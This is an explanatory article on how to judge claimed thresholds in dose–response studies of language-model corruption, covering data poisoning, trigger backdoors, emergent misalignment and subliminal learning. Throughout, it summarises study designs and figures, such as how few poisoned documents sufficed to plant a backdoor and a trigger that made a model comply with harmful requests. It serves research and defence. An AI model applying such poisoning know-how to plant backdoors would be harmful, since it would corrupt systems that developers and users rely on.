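# Distinguishing real thresholds from artifacts in dose–response curves of model corruption

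## What a dose–response study of model corruption measures, and four meanings of "threshold"

In a dose–response study of model corruption, researchers train copies of one AI model, usually a language model, on increasing amounts of bad data and measure how often each copy misbehaves. The name comes from toxicology, where similar experiments relate the amount of a chemical to the harm it does. The bad data may be text that an attacker planted, harmful advice that a developer missed, or material that looks harmless to a human reader.

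Researchers run dose–response studies to learn how much bad data a model can take in before its behavior changes. Several have reported a sudden change, which they call a "critical threshold" or "phase transition". Whether an experiment can support such a claim depends on what it measures and on which of several meanings of "threshold" the claim uses.

### How training data can corrupt a model

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines *data poisoning* as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Such attacks are plausible because developers take much of their training text from the public web, where attackers can post text of their own. Researchers also use "poison" more loosely, for any bad data they mix in on purpose.

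A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a backdoor that made models write gibberish after a trigger, and 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried.

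*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that follows from narrow bad training. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset of such code. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for misbehavior that fine-tuning causes, that appears outside the subject of the training data, and that does not come from a general decline in the model's abilities.

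In *subliminal learning*, a trait passes from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setup. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining lists sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. The effect is fragile. It mostly vanished when Nief and colleagues changed the standing instructions at the top of the conversation between training and testing, and it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small set of added weights.

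### From bad data to a curve

The experiment has much the same steps whatever the kind of corruption. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, carried them out at OpenAI as follows:

1. They mixed correct and incorrect answers into training sets of 6,000 examples, changing the incorrect share from one set to the next.
2. They fine-tuned a model on each mixture.
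3. They sampled each model's answers to questions from outside the training subject, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
4. They had another language model, the "judge", score every answer against a written rubric.
5. They plotted the misalignment score against the share of incorrect data.

With health advice, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were incorrect. With code it took 75%.

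The horizontal axis of a dose–response curve shows the *dose*, the amount of bad data in a model's training. Researchers give it as a count of examples, a fraction of the training set, or a number of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Sixty bad examples in a set of 6,000 are a dose of 60 examples, or 1%. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses the toxicology term "dose" and varies the harmful share of a set of medical advice from 0% to 100%.

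On the vertical axis is the *response*, the measured corruption of the trained model, which is usually the share of its answers that show the bad behavior. For a backdoor this is the *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model does what the poisoner wanted. For emergent misalignment it is the *misalignment rate*. Domingues and colleagues, following Betley's convention, have judges score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence, and then compute

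misalignment rate = (coherent answers with an alignment score below 30) ÷ (all coherent answers),

where a coherent answer is one that scores above 50 for coherence. Both cut-offs are conventions.

The measured response also depends as much on how the model is questioned as on the model itself. Kaplan tested one set of fine-tuned models twice. When the models answered directly, their behavior shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. When they reasoned step by step before answering, they behaved indistinguishably from a model trained on correct advice up to a 75% harmful share, and the change appeared only at 90%. The same weights produced a curve that looks gradual in the first test and abrupt in the second.

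A *run* is one complete training of one model at one dose. Its *seed* is the number that fixes random choices, such as the order of the data, the initial values of any new weights, and sometimes which bad examples go in. Runs that differ only in their seeds can end up quite different. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open-source models and found it consistently across seeds in only two. In the subliminal setting, Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's number lists mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

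A threshold claim is about the *expected response*, the average over all the runs that someone could make at a given dose. Each plotted point estimates that average from very few runs, because runs are expensive. Souly and colleagues trained three models per setting in their main experiment, 72 in all, and Domingues and colleagues trained each of their models once on each dataset. The number of runs is easy to confuse with the number of answers. Nief and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 prompts from each student. Those 5,000 answers measure one student closely, but only more runs can show how another student would have turned out at the same dose.

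### Four things that go by the name of threshold

Write R(d) for the expected response at dose d, and R₀ for the baseline, the response at a dose of zero.

A **jump** is a discontinuity. The expected response changes by a fixed amount A at one dose t, however finely the researcher spaces the doses around it. The formula is a step function:

R(d) = R₀ for d < t, and R(d) = R₀ + A for d ≥ t.

A **kink** is a dose at which the slope changes abruptly while the curve itself stays in one piece. The simplest version is the hinge function, flat up to t and then rising in a straight line with slope s:

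R(d) = R₀ + s · max(0, d − t).

The software package *chngpt*, which Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017) wrote for vaccine research, covers both shapes and two more complex ones. In the "segmented" model, the curve can slope both before and after the kink, and in the "stegmented" model, it jumps and changes slope at the same dose.

A **steep sigmoid** is a smooth S-shaped curve that does most of its rising over a narrow range of doses. The usual formula is the logistic function, with midpoint m and slope b:

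R(d) = R₀ + A / (1 + e^(−b(d − m))).

At the midpoint the curve has made half of its total rise A. Solving 1/(1 + e^(−b(d − m))) = p for d gives the dose at which it has made any other fraction p of the rise, d = m + ln(p/(1 − p))/b. The logarithm is ln 9, about 2.197, for p = 0.9 and −ln 9 for p = 0.1. The *transition width*, the range of doses over which the curve goes from 10% to 90% of its rise, is therefore 2 × 2.197/b, or about 4.39/b.

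Doubling b halves the width, and as b grows without limit, the logistic approaches the step function. One of the two fitting methods in Fong and colleagues' paper replaces the step with a logistic whose b is very large, because a smooth function is easier to optimize. The same limit makes a steep logistic hard to tell apart from a step, and Fong and colleagues call the question of whether a jump occurs "especially challenging". They note that many processes have no true discontinuity, and that a jump is only a convenient approximation to a rapid change.

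A **criterion crossing** is the dose at which the response passes a level c that the researcher picked:

d_c = the smallest d for which R(d) ≥ c.

Toxicologists often define a threshold as the dose that produces a chosen level of effect. *Principles of Food Safety and Toxicological Risk Assessment* (2026), for example, marks the LD₅₀, the dose that kills half of the test animals, on a smooth sigmoid that has no break at that point. For animal studies where experts cannot agree on a better level, the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (2017) recommends defaults of 10% extra risk for yes-or-no outcomes and a 5% change in the mean for continuous measurements. Studies of model corruption also choose levels. Souly and colleagues count their gibberish backdoor as a success when the trigger raises perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable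 the text is, by more than 50. In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) define a "breaking point" as the smallest dose at which a model's rate of flattering agreement exceeds the base model's by 5%, and then describe a sharp phase transition.

The step from one to the other is not valid, as some invented numbers show. Suppose four models misbehave in 2% of their answers when the training data is clean. In the first column below, the response rises by 0.3 points for every point of dose. In the second, it is flat up to a dose of 20%, then rises four times as fast as in the first. The sigmoid has m = 34, b = 0.3 and a total rise of 80 points, so its transition width is about 15 points of dose.

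| Bad data (% of training set) | Straight line | Kink | Steep sigmoid | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 8% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| 30 | 11% | 14% | 21% | 82% |
| 40 | 14% | 26% | 71% | 82% |
| 50 | 17% | 38% | 81% | 82% |
| **Dose at which the response reaches 10%** | **26.7** | **26.7** | **26.7** | **26.7** |

All four curves have a "threshold" at 26.7% in the sense that they cross the chosen level there, but only one of them jumps. The straight line has the same slope at 26.7% as everywhere else. Any curve that starts below the chosen level and ends above it must cross it somewhere, so a crossing shows only that enough bad data corrupts the model.

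Raising the response level from 10% to 50% moves the crossing on the sigmoid from 26.7 to about 35, and the one on the kinked curve to 60. The straight line never reaches 50%, because even a training set made up entirely of bad data yields a response of only 32%. The crossing on the curve with a jump stays at 26.7. A crossing dose that depends heavily on the chosen level reflects the researcher's choice as well as the model.

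All of these formulas also assume that more bad data never reduces the response, which can be false. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) used number lists from a German-speaking teacher to plant a backdoor that made a student answer in German. With the size of the training set fixed, the rate of German answers to prompts containing the trigger rose from 0% to 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of them were. This curve crosses the 10% level twice, so the dangerous doses lie between the two crossings, not everywhere above the first.

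### What turns on the difference

How carefully a developer should clean a dataset depends on which of these shapes the curve has. With the jump in the table, any dose below 26.7% is as safe as clean data, so removing the last few bad examples doesn't help. But the developer needs to measure the dose accurately. If an audit puts the share of bad examples at 25% when it is really 28%, the model misbehaves in 82% of its answers instead of the expected 2%. On the straight line, the same mistake means a rate of 10.4% instead of the expected 9.5%. The kink also has a safe dose, but misbehavior rises more gradually above it than with the jump.

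A steep sigmoid is nearly as dangerous as a jump near its midpoint, but it has no safe dose. At a dose of 10%, the sigmoid in the table is about 0.06 percentage points above baseline. A test of 1,000 answers could not detect that difference, because the model already gives around 20 bad answers per 1,000. Over a million answers, it would add about 600 bad ones.

Toxicologists have argued over this for decades, because a threshold in their sense, a dose below which harm does not increase at all, determines how regulators treat small exposures. According to *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* (2014), government agencies lack solid evidence about the low end of the curve, so by default they draw a straight line down to zero, which assigns some harm to every dose. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception*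 (2011) objects that this contradicts long experience in pharmacology, where changes in cells and molecules fade as exposure falls until no abnormality can be found. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* (2014) replies that observation can neither prove nor disprove a threshold, because every measurement has a detection limit and an effect below it looks the same as no effect.

The detection problem applies directly to language models, but the pharmacologists' argument does not, at least not yet. It relies on evidence about what happens inside the organism at low doses, and the comparable evidence for models so far suggests the opposite. Wang and colleagues tracked an internal feature that they associate with a "toxic persona". Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Kaplan's internal readings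 also changed steadily with the dose while the reasoning model's answers stayed the same. A flat stretch in the response is therefore weak evidence that the bad data had no effect.

A smooth curve allows extrapolation. If the response follows a known formula, a researcher can measure it at large doses, where effects are easy to see, and calculate it at small ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how much poison worsens a model's predictions of clean text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows a power law, C · εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a are constants fitted to the data. They prove that a equals 2 in the simplest smooth case, so a tenth of the poison causes a hundredth of the increase. Their own models gave non-integer exponents, which they trace to an irregularity in the mathematics,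 though the fitted curve has no jump. Both constants changed as training went on and as models got larger, so a forecast for a small dose holds only for models of about the same size at about the same stage of training. Even this limited extrapolation is impossible across a jump, because measurements on one side can't be used to calculate the response on the other.

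## What a few widely spaced doses can and cannot show

When researchers measure a dose–response curve at only a few doses, they have to guess its shape between them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of its answers at one dose and in 98% at the next. A jump, a steep sigmoid and a straight ramp could all fit both measurements. The measurements show roughly where the rise took place and set a minimum for how steep it was at its steepest point. No finite set of doses can establish a jump by itself, because a jump is infinitely steep.

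### The bracket

The *bracket* is the interval between the highest dose tested before the response rose and the lowest dose tested after it. If these doses were 10 and 25 bad examples, a jump from low to high must lie between them. Toxicologists reason the same way. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* places a threshold between the highest dose with no observed effect and the lowest dose with one, and it accepts that no experiment can demonstrate a strict mathematical threshold.

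The lower end of the bracket is only the last dose at which nobody saw a rise. *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* points out that small samples and experimental variability can hide a real change. If a model gives 1 bad answer out of 60, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends up to 8.9%.

Noise can also make a linear relationship appear to have a threshold. *Nonlinearity and thresholds in dose–response relationships for carcinogenicity due to sampling variation* (2005) describes 20 simulated cancer experiments, each with five doses and 50 animals per dose. The true tumor rate rose linearly with dose, from 5% to 25%. Only 8 of the 20 experiments looked linear, while 3 appeared to show a threshold and 4 appeared to show no effect.

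Testing more doses narrows the range in which the rise occurs, but it can't rule out a smooth curve, because a steep enough one can rise entirely between two doses, however close they are. Counts of examples are a partial exception because they are whole numbers. Once a researcher has tested both 22 and 23 bad examples, the useful question is how much the response changes with the extra example.

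### Why a jump claim needs a limit on steepness

Econometricians have proved a general version of this. In a "regression discontinuity" study, they look for a jump in an outcome at a known cutoff, such as the reading score that decides which pupils attend summer school. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, show that the usual tests fail because smooth curves can come arbitrarily close to any curve with a jump.

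A test for a jump has a *size*, the highest probability with which it reports a jump that isn't there, and a *power*, the probability with which it detects a real one. *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2015) proves that the power of any test, including those in common use, can never exceed its size, whatever the sample size. So a test that is sure to detect any real jump, given enough data, will also report a jump on some smooth curve with a probability close to one.

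Assuming smoothness alone does not fix the test. Bertanha and Moreira's result holds even when all the curves considered are infinitely differentiable away from the cutoff, and it also holds for kinks. Economists have an easier problem than researchers who study model corruption, because they know the cutoff in advance and have observations arbitrarily close to it. Researchers who study model corruption have to search for the cutoff with a handful of doses.

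The difficulty goes away if the researcher can assume a maximum slope, C, for the smooth part of the curve. Let the response rise by ΔR over a bracket of width Δx. The smooth part can supply at most C · Δx of that rise, so jumps must supply the rest:

total size of the jumps ≥ ΔR − C · Δx.

If a curve rises 85 points over 15 examples and C is 2 points per example, the smooth part can account for at most 30 points, so at least 55 must come from a jump. If C is 6, the smooth part can account for the whole rise, and there may be no jump. The data are the same in both cases, so C has to come from another source.

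Economists sometimes know enough to limit how steep a curve can be. Discussing a study of summer schools in Chicago, Bertanha and Moreira find it reasonable to assume that one more point on this year's reading test raises next year's average score by less than a point. Nobody has a comparable limit for poisoned examples, but a researcher can still test whether the slope exceeds some stated value inside the bracket. Showing that it does is a weaker result than showing a jump, but a few doses can support it.

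### The lowest slope that fits

For the logistic curve there is an exact formula for the minimum slope. Take a logistic with slope b and midpoint m that runs from 0% to 100%. The *logit* of a proportion p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Taking the logit of the response turns the S-shape into a straight line, logit R(d) = b(d − m). Writing this line for two doses x₁ and x₂ and subtracting removes the midpoint m:

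b = (logit R(x₂) − logit R(x₁)) / (x₂ − x₁).

The researcher doesn't know the true responses, only a confidence interval for each. The shallowest logistic that fits both intervals passes through the upper end of the interval at the lower dose, p₁, and the lower end of the interval at the higher dose, p₂. Therefore

b ≥ (logit p₂ − logit p₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

Dividing 4.39 by this bound gives the largest possible transition width. If the curve starts above 0% or levels off below 100%, the researcher first has to rescale the responses as fractions of the total rise.

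Often the data set no upper limit on how steep the curve could be. When every answer at the higher dose is bad, the confidence interval there extends to 100%, where the logit is infinite. Every steeper logistic curve then fits the data too, and so does a jump.

Extra test prompts slowly raise the lower bound on the curve's steepness. Suppose a model gives no bad answers at the lower dose and only bad answers at the higher one. With 60 prompts at each dose, the difference between the logits is at least 5.5, and with 1,000 prompts it is at least 11.2. Using about 17 times as many prompts therefore only doubles the bound on steepness. Halving the distance between the doses also doubles it, provided that the rates of bad answers at the closer doses are still 0% and 100%.

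### One transition measured twice

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured the same transition twice, first with widely spaced doses and then with closely spaced ones. The dose was the number of poisoned examples added to a fixed clean training set. The model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and the response was the attack success rate on 60 test prompts.

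The coarse sweep had one run at each of six doses. The attack succeeded on 1 of 60 prompts with no poisoned examples, on none with 3 or 5, on 1 with 10, and on all 60 with 25 or 50. On a plot, the success rate appears to jump sharply between 10 and 25 poisoned examples.

The formula gives a more modest result. For 1 success in 60, the exact 95% interval ends at 8.9%, which has a logit of −2.32. For 60 in 60 it begins at 94.0%, with a logit of 2.76. The difference is 5.08, and dividing by the 15 examples between the doses gives a slope of at least 0.34 per example. The transition could therefore be up to 13 examples wide, nearly the whole bracket. (Each end of an interval has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the bound holds with at least 95% confidence, though only for these two trained models. Another pair of runs could come out differently.)

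Lelle wrote that one run per dose at this spacing cannot distinguish a sharp transition from a smooth one with large differences between runs. The finer sweep had three runs at each count from 15 to 24 examples. The fitted curve in the table below comes from a least-squares line through the logits of the ten means. The curve has a slope of 0.40 per example, a midpoint of 17.9 examples and a transition width of 11 examples. The last column shows the shallowest logistic consistent with the coarse sweep.

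| Poisoned examples | Runs | Measured success | Logistic fitted to 15–24 | Shallowest logistic allowed by the coarse sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.7% | 4% | 9% |
| 15 | 3 | 31.1% | 24% | 35% |
| 16 | 3 | 30.6% | 32% | 43% |
| 17 | 3 | 39.4% | 41% | 51% |
| 18 | 3 | 45.6% | 51% | 60% |
| 19 | 3 | 56.1% | 61% | 67% |
| 20 | 3 | 72.8% | 70% | 74% |
| 21 | 3 | 78.9% | 77% | 80% |
| 22 | 3 | 68.9% | 83% | 85% |
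| 23 | 3 | 91.7% | 88% | 89% |
| 24 | 3 | 93.9% | 92% | 92% |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The apparent jump turned out to be a continuous rise. The fitted curve rises by about 10 points per example at its steepest, and the coarse sweep was compatible with a gentler curve that never rises faster than about 8.5 points per example. Someone who saw only the coarse data and assumed that no smooth curve rises faster than 2 points per example would have wrongly inferred a jump of at least 55 points.

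The finer sweep rules out a single jump from almost nothing to almost 100%, but not smaller ones. Lelle tested no counts from 11 to 14, and success had reached 31% by 15, so a jump of nearly 30 points could have occurred in that gap. The largest step between neighboring counts, from 68.9% at 22 to 91.7% at 23, is weak evidence for a jump because the three runs at 22 had a standard deviation of 22 points, which gives their mean a standard error of about 12. The measured curve is also flatter at 10 and closer to 100% at 25 than the logistic fit predicts.

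Lelle names three thresholds on this curve: 15 examples, where the backdoor becomes detectable, 19, where it works about half the time, and 23, where it works more than 90% of the time. Each is a point where the curve crosses a chosen criterion, and an attacker or defender might find them useful. But 15 is the lowest count in the finer sweep, and no counts between 10 and 15 were tested, so detectable success could begin at 11.

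### How the axis changes the apparent sharpness

Doses often span several powers of ten, so researchers like to plot them on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. This changes the slope that a reader sees. If u = ln d, then

dR/du = d · dR/dd,

so the slope on the page is the slope per unit of dose multiplied by the dose. The low end of the curve looks flatter than it would on a linear axis, relative to the high end.

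A straight line looks like a threshold when doses are plotted on a logarithmic axis. In the earlier table of four invented curves, the straight line is at 2.03% at a dose of 0.1%, 2.3% at 1%, 5% at 10% and 32% at 100%. These doses are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, so the curve seems flat for most of the plot before it rises steeply.

*Nonlinearity and thresholds in dose–response relationships for carcinogenicity due to sampling variation* lists logarithmic dose axes as a separate source of false thresholds. The problem is worst when the axis covers a wide range of low doses. *In Search of the Most Relevant Parameter for Quantifying Lung Inflammatory Response* gives an example from toxicology, where the dose is the total surface area of the nanoparticles. On a logarithmic axis, a straight line through the data suggests a threshold at about 7 square centimeters. On a linear axis, the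 same data fit a straight line with no threshold. The paper calls linear axes and accurate measurements at low doses indispensable for determining whether a threshold exists.

A logarithmic axis can also make a rise look gentler, because it stretches the low doses. If the doses run up to 8,000 examples and the response rises between 100 and 250, the rise looks vertical on a linear axis that starts at zero, because it takes up only 2% of the axis. On a logarithmic axis from 100 to 8,000, it takes up 21%.

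Even the question of which of two transitions is sharper can depend on the axis. Lelle repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, again with three runs per dose in the region of the rise. Mean success was 6% at 3 poisoned examples, 26% at 5, 66% at 7, 85% at 10 and 96% at 15. Joining each model's measurements with straight lines gives the doses at which success reaches 10% and 90%:

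| Model | 10% success at | 90% success at | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 11.4 examples | 22.9 examples | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.4 examples | 12.3 examples | 8.9 | 3.6 |

The larger model has the sharper transition on a linear axis, which shows differences between doses, but the smaller model has the sharper one on a logarithmic axis, which shows ratios. Both rankings are valid, so a statement about sharpness needs a unit, either examples or multiples of a dose.

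The choice of dose scale also affects which curve fits. For the larger model, a logistic in the dose itself misses the mean at 7 examples by 19 points, while a logistic in the logarithm of the dose, ln d, comes within about 6 points of all five means. The slope bound also applies to the logistic in ln d if ln(x₂/x₁) replaces x₂ − x₁. For the smaller model's coarse sweep, the bound is 5.08/ln 2.5, or about 5.5 per unit of ln d.

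A true jump shows up on both linear and logarithmic dose axes, because stretching an axis cannot close a gap in a curve. If an apparent threshold disappears when the plot is redrawn on the other axis, it was not a jump. A threshold that appears on both axes may still not be a jump, since a steep sigmoid can look like a cliff on either one. A logarithmic axis has no place for a dose of zero, so the plot must either omit the clean baseline or put it at an arbitrary position on the left.

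### A "sharp phase transition" with one gap in it

Vir and Bhatnagar fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 number sequences from a teacher model trained to flatter its users. At the 250-sequence dose, the student gave flattering agreement about 94% of the time, which they report as a change of more than 50%. From that dose on, the rate varied by no more than about 10 points. They conclude that alignment fails "in a sharp phase transition" rather than gradually.

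Five of the seven doses, those from 500 up, lie on the plateau. They show how high the response goes but almost nothing about how steeply it rises. The evidence about steepness comes almost entirely from the other two doses, 100 and 250.

If we assume, in the claim's favor, that the student had made at most a tenth of its total rise at 100 sequences and at least nine tenths at 250, then the slope is at least 4.39/150, or 0.029 per sequence, and the transition is at most 150 sequences wide. Both a jump at 180 sequences and a steady climb of about a third of a point per sequence would fit, and most people would call the steady climb gradual. Vir and Bhatnagar don't report the number of runs per dose or any confidence intervals, so we can't calculate a more careful bound.

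The GPT-2 bracket of 100 to 250 examples and Lelle's bracket of 10 to 25 both span a factor of 2.5, so they are equally wide on a logarithmic axis. Measured per example, however, the bound on the slope is more than ten times weaker for GPT-2. When Lelle tested doses between 10 and 25, the responses were mostly intermediate.

The "breaking point", set at 5% above the base model, can only be one of the seven doses that Vir and Bhatnagar tested, so any crossing from 101 to 250 sequences would appear as 250. The 5% margin is also smaller than the 10-point wobble on the plateau, so a crossing by that margin could be noise, though the rise they saw at 250 is far too large for that. The students also started as copies of a model already trained to correct its users, which presumably flattered less than the base model. Any early rise from that lower starting point to the base model's level would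 not count toward the breaking point.

The reported phase transition also concerns only flattery. Vir and Bhatnagar write that performance on public tests of truthfulness, safety, helpfulness and reasoning declined steadily. It did so too in most of the control students, which had trained on numbers from the unmodified base model.

### Three thresholds for GPT-4o

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers incorrect. For each domain except code, they made one series of mixtures with obvious errors and another with subtle ones.

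The paper is inconsistent about how much incorrect data causes harm. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance", but according to the results section, the same amounts have "insignificant effects". The paper also describes a "clear threshold" at 50%, while the caption to the alignment plots puts the first noticeable effects after 75%. Some of the disagreement comes from mixing different outcomes, as these figures from the paper's tables show.

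| Incorrect data | Code: poor or dangerous answers | Finance, obvious errors: poor or dangerous answers | Finance, obvious errors: "excellent" answers | Law, subtle errors: "evil" answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o without fine-tuning) | 4 | 0 | 89 | 0% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 17 | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 6 | 0% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 2 | 46.5% |

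The first three columns of results are counts from about 100 questions.

The case for a threshold at 10% depends on the top row. Ouyang and colleagues plot this model as "100% correct", but they never fine-tuned it, so it differs from the model in the next row in both the fine-tuning and the 600 incorrect examples. In finance, "excellent" answers fall from 89 to 16 between these rows, then barely change (14 and 17) as the incorrect share rises to 50%. If the bad data had caused the first drop, five times as much should have caused a further drop. Fine-tuning probably caused most of it, perhaps because the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers would settle the question, but the study does not include one. In both subjects, 10% incorrect data did not visibly increase the number of poor and dangerous answers.

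The threshold at 50% has more support, since poor and dangerous answers become much more common above that dose, but a smooth curve produces the same pattern. For code, a logistic with a slope of 0.042 per point of dose predicts 3, 5, 13, 30 and 45 bad answers at the five doses, and the models gave 3, 5, 10, 29 and 49. With 100 questions per model, all the differences are within sampling error. The logistic's transition width is 104 points, more than the whole range from 0% to 100% incorrect data. In finance the rise is steeper, with a width of about 45 points around a midpoint of 72%, but the curve still has no break at a dose of 50%.

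A curve with a kink fits the code results about as well. If it stays at 4% up to a dose of 44% and then rises one percentage point for each further point of dose, it predicts 4%, 4%, 10%, 35% and 50% at the five doses. Results at these five doses therefore cannot distinguish a safe range from a gradual start, which is the difference that matters to someone deciding how much bad data to tolerate. The paper's captions call the curves "logarithmic", a shape with no threshold. Ouyang and colleagues say they trained every mixture with three seeds, but the tables give only one figure per mixture, with no measure of spread.

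The claim about 75% concerns alignment, and the law models' results look most like a jump. With subtle errors, none of their answers to general questions counted as evil at 75%, and 46.5% did at 90%. The published percentages fit about 43 answers per model, so these results would be 0 of 43 and 20 of 43. The true rate is then at most 8% at the 75% dose and at least 31% at the 90% dose. On a logistic that ends at 100%, this means a slope of at least 0.11 per point of dose, and the transition could be as much as 41 points wide. With obvious errors, the law models' rate was already 2.3% at 75% and rose to 29.7% at 90%. The code models gave no evil answers at any dose. For health, the paper repeats the finance figures, so the claim can't be checked from the tables. Two more mixtures for the law models, at 80% and 85% incorrect, would give better evidence on whether there is a jump than all the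 mixtures at 50% and below.

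## Count, fraction and clean data: choosing the dose axis

Ouyang and colleagues' law models gave no evil answers with 75% incorrect data and many with 90%. In a set of 6,000 examples, the 90% mixture has 900 more incorrect answers than the 75% mixture and 900 fewer correct ones. Either change could have caused the rise, and a percentage axis doesn't separate them.

Researchers can plot the same trained models against the number of bad examples, their share of the data, or the number of training updates that included them. A threshold on one of these axes can move or disappear on another.

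### Three ways to raise the dose

Suppose a training set has n_p bad (poisoned) examples and n_c clean ones. The bad fraction is

f = n_p / (n_p + n_c).

A *training step* is one update of the model's weights, based on a small group of examples called a *batch*. An *epoch* is one pass through the whole training set. The length of training is therefore

steps = epochs × (n_p + n_c) / batch size.

A researcher who raises n_p always changes something else as well.

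| Design | Stays fixed | Changes along with the bad count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add bad data to a fixed clean set | Clean count | Fraction, total size, steps | Lelle |
| Replace clean data with bad data | Total size, steps | Fraction, clean count | Wang and colleagues |
| Train on bad data alone | Fraction (always 100%) | Total size, steps | Vir and Bhatnagar |

Adding bad data is the cleanest of these designs when the doses are small, because a hundred bad examples on top of 10,000 clean ones lengthen training by only 1%. But the count and the fraction of bad examples then rise almost in proportion, so you can't tell from a single sweep which of them matters.

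Replacing clean examples with bad ones keeps the number of training steps constant, but it also reduces the amount of clean data, so a rise in misbehavior may come from that loss.

Training on bad data alone avoids that problem, but the number of training steps then grows with the dose. For the same number of epochs, a model trained on 8,000 sequences takes 80 times as many steps as one trained on 100. Running more epochs at the small doses can equalize the number of steps, but it also repeats each bad example more often.

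Telling count and fraction apart takes a grid, with several bad counts tried at several sizes of training set.

### Where the count fits and the fraction fails

Souly and colleagues built such a grid for pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three seeds per dose, which gives the 72 models mentioned earlier.

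A poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with the trigger, and ended in 400 to 900 random tokens. After training, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, well above the cut-off of 50 for a successful attack.

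The fraction can't explain this pattern. A poisoned document averages 1,680 tokens, so 100 of them made up 0.0028% of the smallest dataset (6 billion tokens), where the attack failed. In the largest dataset (260 billion tokens), 250 documents made up only 0.00016%, and the attack succeeded. Any cut-off between 100 and 250 documents separates the failures from the successes, but no cut-off on the fraction does, because the successful fraction was 17 times lower than the failed one.

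Those two counts only bracket the threshold. The smallest successful dose that Souly and colleagues tried was 250 documents, but 110 might have been enough.

The wide bracket also limits the claim that the required number is nearly constant. The number must be above 100 on the smallest dataset and at most 250 on the largest, so it grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the data grew 43-fold. If it follows a power of the dataset size, the exponent is below ln 2.5 / ln 43, or about 0.24. The results clearly exclude a fixed fraction, which would need an exponent of 1, but an exponent of 0.24 would still roughly triple the required number for every hundredfold increase in data.

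Model size also complicates the comparison, because the largest models were trained on the largest datasets. Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could offset any dilution by the extra clean data. They varied the amount of data only fourfold at a fixed model size.

They also plotted success against the number of poisoned documents seen so far in each run. Models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after seeing similar numbers, especially in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. Plotting the data this way gives many more doses per run. But a model that has seen 150 of its 500 poisoned documents is less than a third of the way through training, so it is not equivalent to a finished model that received 150 in total.

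In fine-tuning, too, the count mattered most. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Varying the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, so the fraction needed fell from 5–9% in the smallest set to 0.05–0.09% in the largest.

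For the German backdoor, an automated search for a formula returned

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the training set and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving for β gives

β = [ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/success rate)] / ln(1/0.9).

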